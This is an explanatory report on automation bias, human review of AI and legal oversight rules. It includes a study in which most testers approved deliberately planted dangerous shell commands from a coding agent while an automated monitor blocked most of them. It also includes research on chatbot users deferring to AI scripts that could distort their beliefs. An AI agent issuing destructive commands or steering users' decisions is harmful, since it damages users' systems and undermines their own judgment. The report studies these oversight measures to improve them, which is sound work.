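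In October 2026 SIFMA, a trade association for American securities firms, and KPMG published a survey of more than 2,100 US investors. Randall (2026) reports in *Investors still want advisors, even as AI expands investment choices* that trust in advice from AI alone had fallen and that demand for human guidance was growing in every generation. Some of SIFMA's members sell such guidance, so they have an interest in this result. Even if the result is accurate, Kappes and colleagues' experiments suggest that investors who prefer a human adviser may follow a machine just as readily when they consult one.

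Surveys are useful for learning who uses AI, what they use it for and whether they would choose it over a person, but they are much less useful for measuring deference. "AI" can mean a spam filter to one respondent and a medical chatbot to another, and a person may trust one and not the other. Someone who says they always check may mean only that they read the answer through. Falling trust could mean that people have become too suspicious of good systems or appropriately suspicious of bad ones, and the survey answers alone don't show which.

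Above all, respondents can't observe what they would have decided without the machine. A survey could estimate this by giving them a few questions with advice assigned at random. Researchers could then compare how much the advice changed people's answers with how much people thought it had.

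## Human oversight of AI advice in deployed systems and in law

Organisations often assign a person to check a machine's advice, and some laws require it. This reduces errors only if the reviewer corrects more of the machine's mistakes than they introduce by overruling correct answers. Researchers can measure both in a laboratory, but rarely in a working system.

### When review makes things worse

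A simple formula gives the share of outputs that are still wrong after review:

errors after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Here e is the machine's error rate, c is the share of its errors that reviewers fix, and f is the share of its correct outputs that they override.

Suppose a machine produces 1,000 outputs and 10% are wrong. Reviewers catch half of the 100 errors, which leaves 50. They also override 6% of the 900 correct outputs, which adds 54. Review has therefore raised the total to 104 errors, and the error rate from 10% to 10.4%, even though reviewers were about eight times as likely to reject a wrong output as a correct one.

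Review reduces errors only if reviewers correct more outputs than they spoil. This means that ec must be greater than (1 − e)f, where e is the share of outputs that are wrong, c is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct, and f is the share of correct outputs that they spoil. An organisation can therefore find out whether review is helping by checking whether corrections outnumber new errors in a sample of overrides, without finding the errors that everyone missed.

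The condition becomes harder to meet as machines improve, because reviewers have fewer errors to catch and more correct answers they could wrongly change. The table assumes that reviewers always catch half of the errors.

| Machine's error rate | Review helps only if reviewers wrongly override fewer than |
|---|---|
| 20% | 12.5% of correct outputs |
| 10% | 5.6% |
| 5% | 2.6% |
| 1% | 0.5% |

In a pilot study by Choudhury and colleagues, nurses and physicians rejected 50% of a system's wrong recommendations and 16% of its correct ones. They improved on the system because it was wrong about half the time. If it had been wrong 10% of the time, the same rejection rates would have raised the error rate to 19.4%.

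Deference lowers both c and f. A reviewer who approves everything leaves the error rate at e, so the review wastes time but does no direct damage. If the reviewers in the first example approved half of the outputs without looking, the error rate would fall slightly, from 10.4% to 10.2%. If better reviewers, who wrongly overrode only 1% of correct outputs, did the same, it would rise from 5.9% to about 8%. Deference therefore does most harm when it replaces good checking, or when an organisation relies on checks that nobody is making.

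The formula counts all errors equally, which is often unrealistic. If missing an error is ten times as bad as spoiling a correct output, the reviewers in the first example are well worth having, because the 50 errors they catch matter far more than the 54 they add.

### Approving a coding agent's commands

The analysts in Herdağdelen and colleagues' study used the agent Claude Code, which originally asked users for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%.

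A high approval rate doesn't prove deference, because most of the commands are probably safe. If 10 in 1,000 commands were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99%. Like any agreement rate, the 97% also doesn't show whether the commands that users reject are the dangerous ones.

Users reject 39% of the agent's plans, according to Anthropic, though they may do so because they want something different rather than because they have found a mistake. The approval rate leaves out commands that users have chosen not to review. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can change or delete almost anything on a computer.

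Anthropic measured how often people catch dangerous commands in a coding study. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests, as one would expect if approving safe commands had become a habit.

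These testers may have been less careful than ordinary users, because they were working in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose. The study also gives only c, the share of dangerous commands that users catch. Ordinary users reject 3% of requests. If dangerous commands are rare, nearly all of those rejected requests must be safe, so f, the share of safe commands that users reject, is about 3%. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and users catch 13.6% of those, they would reject about 220 safe commands for each dangerous one they catch. Even this could be worthwhile, since a needless rejection may waste a few seconds and a deleted database could destroy months of a company's work.

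Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, did better than the human testers. It blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, including 800 that testers had approved, and allowed only six that testers had stopped. Anthropic has an interest in this result, because customers get more work out of an agent that doesn't keep stopping to ask. It also did not report how many safe commands auto mode or the testers would have rejected. But the gap in catch rates is very large, and in August 2026 the company made auto mode the default on several of its plans. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

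### Treating a chatbot as an authority

People who ask a chatbot for personal advice are usually the only ones who review that advice. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for signs that users were giving up their own judgment. An AI model rated the conversations so that no researcher had to read them.

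One of the signs was "authority projection", in which a user treats the AI as a source of superior or definitive guidance. A mild example is "you're the expert on this", and a severe one is "I submit to your wisdom completely". Anthropic's summary of the research, *Disempowerment patterns*, reports severe cases in about 1 in 3,900 conversations, which would be fewer than 400 in the whole sample, and mild cases in about 1 in 175.

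Users most often gave the AI the role of an expert, mentor or adviser. Some called it "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. But the rating model also flagged many conversations in which users had told the AI to call *them* "Master", so the figures include some cases of the opposite behaviour.

Sharma and colleagues do not regard deference as harmful in itself, since people appropriately treat doctors as authorities, but they are more concerned about what it might lead to. Conversations with more authority projection were more likely to show signs that the user had adopted a false belief or done something they regretted. This is only a correlation, and people in a crisis may be more likely both to look for an authority and to make decisions they regret.

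These rates don't measure how common deference is, because most people who defer don't announce it. The analysts who chose their agent's preferred option 86% of the time would probably have shown no authority projection. A better clue is how often people hand over personal decisions. Users delegated significant decisions or actions to a moderate degree in about 1 in 113 conversations, for example by repeatedly asking what to do. They rarely objected to what the AI produced. Typically, it wrote a complete message to a partner or relative, and the user accepted it with a word such as "perfect".

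Anthropic emphasises that the users asked for this guidance and that the AI did not push it on them. In a separate sample of rated conversations, users gave above-average approval to those in which the AI could have distorted their beliefs, values or actions. Approval fell below average when there were signs that users had acted on the AI's scripts or moral judgments, but not when they had adopted a false belief. A company that relied on ratings to find harmful advice would therefore miss cases where users still believed it.

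### Officials who overrule the machine

Some of the best evidence that people can catch a machine's errors in real work comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that used public records to score each family's risk from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would have to leave home scored 18 or higher, the tool labelled the investigation "mandatory", although staff could still decline it with a supervisor's approval.

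A software fault made the tool misread some records, often as zeros, so it sometimes displayed the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had done. Staff investigated 66% of all cases labelled "mandatory", but only 57% of those labelled in error.

Staff were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. After investigating, caseworkers opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

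Staff could have produced this pattern without suspecting a fault, because someone who ignored the score and judged each case on the call and the records would also investigate more of the families whose scores were too low. But the staff did not ignore the score completely. After the tool arrived, the investigation rate for families who would correctly get the "mandatory" label rose from 58% to 71%, while the overall rate stayed at around 45%. Staff seem to have used the score as one piece of evidence among several.

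De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff did well because they could still see the original records, including those the tool had misread, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The radiologists and ear doctors in the experiments with planted errors mostly had only an image. If this explanation is right, future staff who have always had a score may be worse at overruling it. The study could not test this, because it examined decisions staff had already made. It also judged those decisions against the tool's corrected score, which could itself be wrong about a family.

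Staff can also catch errors in individual cases without finding their cause. They made many good decisions despite the faulty scores, but the tool kept producing faulty scores. A county that regularly looked for clusters of overrides might find such a fault sooner.

People can override advice often and still do so unfairly. In experiments in the Netherlands, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave people a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. People were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert, so the researchers found no evidence of automation bias. In one experiment, however, people were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, with no significant difference between predictions from an algorithm and those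 from a human expert.

The published version of the research (2023) includes a further experiment with civil servants, which did not find this selective pattern. It took place soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities wrongly accused many families of childcare-benefit fraud, and the researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. The earlier result still shows why an average catch rate can mislead. If reviewers catch 70% of the errors that harm one group and 30% of those that harm another, and the two groups suffer equally many errors, the average is 50%.

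Military samples may also be less deferential than the public. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found less automation bias in a sample from the US Military Academy than in the general population. The paper also notes that the risks of military AI come from bad decisions by senior leaders as well as from individual operators. The British Post Office shows how much harm an organisation can do when its leaders insist that a faulty system is reliable.

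### The Post Office and Horizon

Horizon was accounting software made by Fujitsu for Post Office branches. Subpostmasters owned many of these branches and ran them as small businesses. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office often treated it as the subpostmaster's debt, and in many cases as theft.

According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from the Horizon accounting software. There had been 90 convictions in the previous 11 years, so the rate rose from about eight a year to more than 50. An increase this large was a reason to check the software, even though better accounting software might also catch more thieves.

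A system can be right in nearly every case and still be wrong about most of the people it implicates. Suppose that 20 subpostmasters in a network of 10,000 branches steal in a given year, and software faults create false shortfalls in 50 other branches. The accounts are right in 99.5% of branches. But if every theft also shows up as a shortfall, 50 of the 70 shortfalls (71%) are false, so a prosecutor who relied on the system's overall accuracy would be wrong about most of the defendants.

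In December 2019 a High Court judge, Mr Justice Fraser, found that software errors could have caused such shortfalls. In May 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing the convictions. A public inquiry published the first part of its findings in July 2025. The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports that the inquiry concluded Post Office bosses should have known the system was faulty but maintained that it was accurate. The inquiry also found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them.

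Horizon involved more than automation bias. The Post Office had money and a reputation to protect, so some of its staff may have defended the software without believing in it. The people who used Horizon every day were often the ones who said it was wrong, but investigators and courts gave their word less weight than the computer's output, and the law encouraged courts to do so.

### The presumption that computers work

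Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a government call for evidence, describes this as a common-law rule.

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to require anyone relying on computer evidence to show that the computer was operating properly and that any faults had not affected its output, as a speaker in the House of Lords explained in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended that courts instead presume that computers work, according to Computer Weekly. Parliament repealed Section 69 in 1999.

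The practical case for the change was that computers produce evidence in a huge number of trials, and requiring an expert to vouch for every till receipt or telephone record would be slow and expensive. The presumption also doesn't stop a defendant from challenging a computer. But a challenge needs evidence, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of the evidence about Horizon's faults. According to *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, from Bentham's Gaze, the Post Office relied on the presumption in its prosecutions.

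The rule is a form of default deference without the conditions that Lange thinks should apply. It doesn't depend on a system's record, so a new accounting program gets the same benefit of the doubt as a well-tested clock.

The law in England and Wales still presumes that computer evidence is reliable, despite the Post Office Horizon scandal. When the government opened its call for evidence in January 2025, the justice minister Sarah Sackman warned against accepting digital evidence with "no questions asked". In February 2026 the law reform charity JUSTICE, in its *Victims and Courts Bill* briefing, supported an amendment that would have set conditions for admitting computer evidence. When peers returned to the issue on 10 March, one called it an "absurdity" that the law still presumed such evidence to be reliable. As of September 2026, the government's page for the call for evidence listed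 no outcome.

Restoring the old rule would not be enough for AI. Facial recognition software can work as designed and still pick out the wrong person, as it did in Fargo. A court needs to know how often the system is wrong in cases like the one before it, and proof that the computer was operating properly would not show this.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education and policing. Companies that supply these systems must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The design must also enable these people to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly and describes as the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output. Another article requires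 organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 mainly addresses c in the formula. It includes a warning about relying on the machine too much but none about rejecting good advice, even though wrongful overrides can cancel out the benefit of review. It also sets no minimum catch rate, so a supplier could give reviewers clear instructions and a stop button without anyone knowing whether they catch 80% of errors or 8%. Article 14's effectiveness also depends heavily on whether being aware of automation bias reduces the bias, which researchers have tested separately.

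The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate. Suppose two reviewers each catch 50% of false matches and wrongly reject 6% of true ones, their errors are independent, and a match counts only if both confirm it. Together they catch 75% of false matches and reject about 12% of true ones. If 10% of matches are false, total errors rise to about 13%, compared with 10.4% for one reviewer. The rule still makes sense, because accepting a false match can put an innocent person in jail, which is worse than the police losing a lead when a true match is rejected.

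This calculation is weakest in assuming that reviewers make mistakes independently. Two officers who compare the same photographs tend to make the same mistake, so a second reviewer would probably help more by checking other evidence, as the Fargo case suggests.

Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which came into force on 27 July, postponed it. According to National Law Review, it will now apply to stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, credit assessment and law enforcement, from 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* adds that the amendment clarifies the scope of a grace period.

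The delay gives the EU's standards bodies time to write technical standards. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that a company that follows these standards will be presumed to comply with the law. The standards could therefore matter more than the wording of Article 14. Oversight will have to work in practice if they require suppliers to test how many errors reviewers catch, but it may not if they require only a training manual. Suppliers and users of AI must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy.

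### Should the law rely on human review?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that called for people to oversee algorithms in government. He argued that the evidence suggests people cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms seem acceptable by creating a false sense of security and letting agencies and suppliers blame the person who was supposed to catch the error.

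Green proposes moving the burden from individual reviewers to institutions. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public could then review and approve the plan before the agency adopted the system. The agency could not answer a complaint about a system's 10% error rate just by promising that staff would review every case.

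The Allegheny study is a good reason to doubt the strongest form of the first part of Green's argument. The hotline staff overruled the tool's scores more often when the scores were wrong. But they had better evidence than most reviewers have, and they still investigated 57% of the cases that the tool had wrongly labelled "mandatory". The study fits his more modest claim that an agency should have to show that oversight works in its own setting.

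In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price defend human involvement on different grounds. They point out that besides correcting errors, people in automated systems may explain a decision, treat the person affected with dignity, or take responsibility for the outcome. Someone who loses a benefit may want a human to hear their case even if the human is no more accurate than the machine. This is a good reason to keep people involved, but it doesn't justify telling the public that their involvement makes the system safer. The three scholars want lawmakers to be clear about which role a person is supposed to fill.

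Johann Laux, writing about the AI Act in 2023, accepts that human overseers are unreliable and argues that institutions should plan for this. Democracies do not assume that officials are competent and honest, so they use safeguards such as shared decisions, limited terms and duties to give reasons. Laux would apply similar safeguards to the people who oversee AI. Like Green, he wants institutions to check whether reviewers are doing their job. The two differ mainly in how much they expect from individual reviewers once those safeguards are in place.

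Horizon is a problem for both proposals. The Post Office had lawyers, managers and its own investigators, and it defended the software for years. An agency that writes its own justification for an algorithm may do the same, which is why the public review in Green's plan matters so much. Outside reviewers would need access to fault records and to cases where staff had disagreed with the machine.

They would also need a way to measure c and f, which is harder in some jobs than others. Anthropic could safely show programmers a dangerous command because nothing would happen if they approved it, but a child-welfare agency can't plant false risk scores in real reports of abuse. It would have to learn from accidental faults, as De-Arteaga and colleagues did, or have experienced staff judge a random sample of cases without the score and compare their decisions with those of colleagues who saw it.

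## Whether warnings and training reduce the bias

Article 14 of the EU AI Act relies partly on reviewers remaining aware of automation bias. Making people aware is cheap, since one sentence on a screen can warn every user of a system. Whether it works may depend on what people become aware of. "Awareness" can mean four different things:

- knowing that AI can be wrong
- knowing how often a particular system is wrong
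- knowing that people tend to trust machines too much
- having seen the system fail

A person can know a system's error rate, have caught some of its errors, or know that people trust machines too much, without the other two being true. A clerk may know that a system is wrong 5% of the time without having noticed an error. A doctor who has caught several errors may not suspect that she misses others. Knowing the error rate can help people decide how much to check, but not which answers to check. Knowing that people trust machines too much should make them doubt their sense that they have checked enough, although the bias blind spot may make them think this applies only to others.

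Knowing that a machine can be wrong is not enough to prevent deference. The students in Skitka's NASA experiment followed most of their aid's wrong instructions despite a warning that it could fail. But every student with the aid had heard the warning, so the experiment can't show whether they would have made more errors without the warning. Researchers have to warn some people and not others to find that out.

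### Warnings in a simulated diagnosis

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested such warnings in three experiments. Participants pretended to be clinicians and classified images of tissue samples as positive or negative for an invented disease. Each sample contained dark and light cells, and the more common colour determined the answer. Participants practised first, and the researchers excluded anyone who could not learn the rule.

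Participants then classified 60 samples with an AI recommendation above each one. The recommendation was right for 50 samples and wrong for the other ten, which all had the same mix of cells (40% dark and 60% light in the first experiment). Participants could tell from the colours that these ten recommendations were wrong. They then classified 25 more samples without the AI. Vicente and Matute had found in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* that people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its mistakes without it.

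The first experiment tested whether knowing the error rate helps. The researchers told some students that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told others that 80% were correct, and gave the rest no figure. The other two experiments tested a general warning that AI systems are "not infallible" and can be biased. The table shows how often people misclassified the type of sample that the AI got wrong.

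| Experiment | What people were told | Errors with AI on | Errors after AI was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "20% wrong" (64 people) | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% correct" (52) | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | No figure (59) | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning (100) | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning (98) | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning (81) | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning (84) | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, but never any AI (78) | 4% | 6% |

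In the first experiment, students made the fewest errors on average after reading "20% wrong", more after reading "80% correct", and the most with no figure, but only part of this ordering was statistically significant. The researchers divided the ten misleading samples into an earlier and a later block of five. In the later block, students who had read "20% wrong" made significantly fewer errors than those who had no figure (p = 0.022, meaning chance alone would produce a difference this large about 2% of the time). The groups did not differ significantly in the earlier block or after the AI was turned off. "80% correct" was not significantly better than no figure (p = 0.26), and the two wordings did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.997).

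Vicente and Matute nevertheless recommend emphasising a system's error rate over its accuracy. That advice is easy to follow, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. They also cite research by Kim and Song, who found that people accepted fewer of an AI's recommendations when given a performance figure. Again, it made no difference whether the figure was worded as "80% accuracy" or "a 20% error rate".

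The students' own estimates also cast doubt on whether an accurate figure is what protects people. At the end, students who had received no figure estimated that the AI was wrong 22% of the time, which was closer to the true rate of 17% than the estimates of students who had read "20% wrong" (27%) or "80% correct" (35%). Yet the students with no figure had made the most errors. They may have worked out the rate only towards the end, too late to help. Or the figure may help mainly by reminding students to look at the sample, in which case its exact value matters little.

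### The same warning, tested twice

In the second experiment, the general warning nearly halved errors while the AI was on, and the improvement continued after the AI was turned off. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant (p = 0.005). In the third experiment, the same warning lowered errors by only three percentage points while the AI was on, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Weighted by number of participants, the average error rates across both experiments are about 24% with the warning and 32% without it. The true effect is probably somewhere between the two results.

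In the third experiment, people who had the AI's help still misclassified about a third of the samples that the AI got wrong, even after reading that AI makes mistakes, while people who worked alone misclassified only 4% of them. More than 80% of those with the AI said they had noticed errors in its recommendations. This is strong evidence of automation bias, because the answer was on the screen and nearly everyone could see it without the AI.

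The AI helped with some samples. People working alone misjudged the mix of cells they found hardest 13% of the time, compared with 3% to 5% for people who had the AI. But across all 60 samples, people made about twice as many errors with the AI (6%) as without it (3%).

Vicente and Matute conclude from the third experiment that the warning kept people from learning the AI's mistake. After the AI was turned off, unwarned people still made significantly more errors than people who had never used it, while warned people did not. But the difference between the warned and unwarned groups was not significant, which weakens the evidence for this conclusion. The second experiment is better evidence that a warning can reduce these lasting errors.

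After the AI was turned off in the first two experiments, people also classified samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells. Those who had read a warning were about as likely as the others to classify these samples in the direction of the AI's earlier mistakes. A warning may therefore help people most when they can see that the AI is wrong, and least in ambiguous cases, where they have little else to guide them.

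### Checking more without choosing better

People can check a tissue sample quickly, but in many jobs checking means opening files and comparing documents. A warning could increase that effort without improving the decision.

*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 93 people, mostly students, who played recruiters. For each of two jobs, they chose five of ten applicants using a dashboard that rated each applicant's suitability. The researchers had deliberately made three of the ten ratings wrong. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it did not recognise an academic title. Participants could discover these errors only by opening the applicants' profiles.

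One group read a basic description of the dashboard. Another also read a warning that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check all the relevant information. For the first job, the warned group opened an average of 15 pages of detailed information about applicants, compared with 8 in the basic group. For the second job, the warned group spent about twice as long reading transcripts of the applicants' conversations with a chatbot. Most other measures of checking did not differ significantly between the two groups.

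The extra checking did not lead to significantly better choices. The warned group averaged 4.39 correct choices out of five for each job, while the basic group averaged 4.10 for the first and 4.46 for the second. These scores left little room for improvement, so a harder task might have shown a benefit. Across all participants, those who checked more chose better, but this may be because careful people are both more likely to check and better at choosing.

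The warned group also rated its own decisions more highly (4.3 out of 5, compared with 3.7). Two of the four questions behind the rating asked whether people had considered all the information and whether they had accepted the dashboard's ratings unchecked, so people who had opened more pages could truthfully give themselves a higher score. The higher ratings could still be a problem if a warning makes reviewers more confident without making them more accurate.

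*The application of AI in digital HRM* (Malin, Fleiß and colleagues, 2024), a related recruitment study, also found no sign that explaining the machine's weaknesses helps people make better use of what they read. The explanation did not change the relationship between how much of the available information people searched and how well they chose.

### Teaching people about the bias itself

Skitka and her colleagues tested a more specific lesson in another of their NASA experiments. They trained 144 students on the same flight simulation as before, some working alone and others in pairs, and again told them all that the aid could fail. The rest of the training took one of three forms:

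| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| You can check the aid against the gauges and map | 3.84 (64%) |
| You must check it | 3.31 (55%) |
| You must check it, because people tend to rely on such aids too much and make two kinds of error | 2.59 (43%) |

Students who learned about the bias made significantly fewer commission errors than either of the other groups. The order to check every instruction did not significantly improve performance by itself. The researchers also added the word "Verify" to each of the aid's messages for half of the students in every group, but this did not significantly improve performance either.

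The explanation may have worked because it gave students a reason to check. It described how people go wrong and how to avoid it, while "Verify" was one more word on a busy screen. But the explanation also revealed what the experiment was about. Someone who has just heard that people follow wrong instructions from computers will expect some wrong instructions, and may be more alert during an hour-long laboratory session than they would be over a year at work.

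None of the training reduced omission errors. Students missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, whatever their training. A trained person can avoid a commission error by stopping to check the aid's message. Avoiding an omission error means watching the gauges all the time, because there is no message to check, and the students had to do this while following a moving target.

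Ten years later, Parasuraman and Manzey wrote in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Skitka's results are consistent with this if "prevented" means eliminated, since even the students who knew about the bias followed 43% of the wrong instructions. But their training removed about a third of the commission errors, and a reduction that size would be worthwhile in a cockpit or a hospital.

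### Letting people see the system fail

People may take a risk more seriously after they have experienced it. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this with 24 people who ran a simulated industrial process with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some experienced the aid missing faults, while the others only heard that it might fail.

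Participants who had experienced the misses later watched more carefully for faults the alarm might overlook, and made fewer omission errors. But they checked the aid's diagnoses no more carefully than the other group, and followed wrong ones (commission errors) about as often. They seem to have learned about the particular failure they had seen without becoming more suspicious of the aid in general. With so few participants, though, the researchers could easily have missed a modest effect on commission errors.

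Together with Skitka's results, this suggests that explanation and experience may help with different errors. Explaining the bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, while experiencing missed alarms reduced omission errors but not commission errors. A hospital that wants its staff to notice what an AI system overlooks may therefore need to show them examples of overlooked tumours, since a lecture on wrong diagnoses may not be enough.

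Other research supports the value of experience. Kupfer and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Bahner and colleagues, in which people who had experienced a system's errors during training later checked its advice more. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed, and whether that failure was their first or second. They found that failures affected people more strongly than successes did.

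But seeing a machine fail doesn't always make people better at resisting its errors. The nurses and physicians in Choudhury and colleagues' study accepted half of the AI's wrong recommendations despite immediate feedback. Some of the people who followed a robot through smoke had just watched it go to the wrong room. Seeing a failure helps most when people learn from it where to look next time. Bahner and colleagues' participants could watch the process themselves after a missed alarm, but the nurses and physicians had no similar clue about where to look.

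### Physicians with 20 hours of training

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. The course covered what language models can do, how to write instructions for them, and how to evaluate their output critically.

The study ran from June to August 2025 and gave each physician 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients. Physicians could consult their usual reference sources and recommendations from ChatGPT, running GPT-4o. A randomly chosen half were offered error-free recommendations, while the rest were offered recommendations with deliberate errors for three of the six patients. About 70% of the participants in both groups consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

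Three other physicians, who didn't know which group a participant was in, scored the quality of the diagnostic reasoning. Participants averaged 85% with error-free recommendations and 73% with the flawed set, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). They put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76% with the flawed set, an adjusted difference of 18 points.

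These averages include the three patients for whom both groups saw sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those patients, the errors lowered reasoning scores by about 28 points and the rate of correct first diagnoses by about 37 points in the cases where they appeared. Wrong advice still misled physicians who had twenty hours of training.

The training may still have helped, but the trial couldn't measure its effect because every physician had taken the course. If untrained physicians would have lost 28 points on the overall score instead of 14, the training halved the loss, but if they would also have lost 14, it made no difference. The course might even have increased deference, because people who learn how to get good answers from a language model may come to trust it more. To measure the effect of the training, researchers would have to assign physicians to the course at random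 and then give wrong advice to some physicians in each group.

The trial also had no group that worked without AI. Error-free recommendations may have raised scores above what the physicians would have achieved alone, so part of the 14-point difference may reflect help that the other group didn't receive rather than harm from the errors. The result shows that the quality of the advice strongly affected trained physicians, but it doesn't show how many correct diagnoses the errors led them to give up.

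### Does general knowledge of AI help?

People also learn about AI from work, news and everyday use. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, examined whether this knowledge is related to deference. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether pictures of aircraft showed their own country's planes or an enemy's. After each answer, participants usually received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answers. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right.

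Horowitz and Kahn also gave each person a score for AI background, based on factual knowledge, familiarity and experience. Their statistical model predicted that people with the lowest scores would change their answers after 20% of AI recommendations, compared with 25% for people with somewhat higher scores and 16% for those with the highest. They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. On this view, complete beginners distrust AI, people with a little knowledge trust it too much, and people who know more are better at judging when to rely on it.

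There is little evidence for the last step. Only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both factual questions about AI correctly, and three-quarters of participants had a background score below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate for the highest scores therefore depends on few people and on the shape of the fitted curve. The researchers also measured background instead of assigning it, so people with high scores may have differed in other ways.

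The curve also combines right and wrong recommendations. The fall from 25% to 16% shows that knowledgeable people changed their answers less often, but it doesn't show whether they rejected more bad advice, more good advice, or more of both.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and a colleague later analysed responses to right and wrong AI advice separately. They compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy with 702 young, university-educated members of the earlier sample. The cadets knew much more about AI and had received some training in its use. After adjusting for differences such as age, trust in AI and performance in practice rounds, the researchers estimated that cadets followed about 8% of the AI's wrong recommendations on the easier pictures, compared with about 18% for the comparison group.

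The researchers suggest that the academy's training may explain the gap, but in the same analysis, AI background did not significantly predict who would follow wrong advice. The cadets' skill at the task may have protected them instead. They got 77% of the practice pictures right, while the public got 52%, barely better than chance with two possible answers. People who are guessing have little reason to stick with their first answer. The researchers adjusted for this difference, but five practice pictures are a crude measure of skill. The public also took part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, while the cadets took part in 2025.

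The cadets responded more to information about the adviser than the matched members of the public did. They changed their answers after 8.5% of recommendations from an AI or analyst described as extensively trained and tested, compared with 4.6% when the adviser was described as still in training. For the public, the figures were 11.7% and 11.4%. Both kinds of adviser were equally accurate in the experiment, so making the distinction did not help the cadets, but it would be useful if such descriptions were true.

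### Whether people also reject good advice

In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, people made very few errors on the samples where the AI was right, whether or not they had received information about its accuracy. The experiment therefore gave no sign that a warning reduces overreliance simply by making people reject more of the AI's advice, right or wrong.

This is a weak test because the task was easy: people who distrusted the AI could get the right answer by looking at the colours. A physician who distrusts a correct diagnosis may have nothing equally good to replace it with. A warning that helps with a mediocre system could also do harm with an excellent one, as human review can, because people may reject more right recommendations as well as more wrong ones. Suppose a warning leads people to reject an extra 13% of wrong recommendations, roughly the effect in Vicente and Matute's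 second experiment, and there are only two possible answers. If the AI is wrong 17% of the time, the warning reduces errors only if people reject fewer than an extra 2.7% of right recommendations. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, that limit falls to about 0.13%.

Vicente and Matute cite research by Gaba and colleagues in which people were less likely to trust a fair model when it came with an explicit warning about bias. Experiencing failure can also make people worse at later deciding when to rely on an AI, as it did in Zhou and colleagues' trivia experiment.

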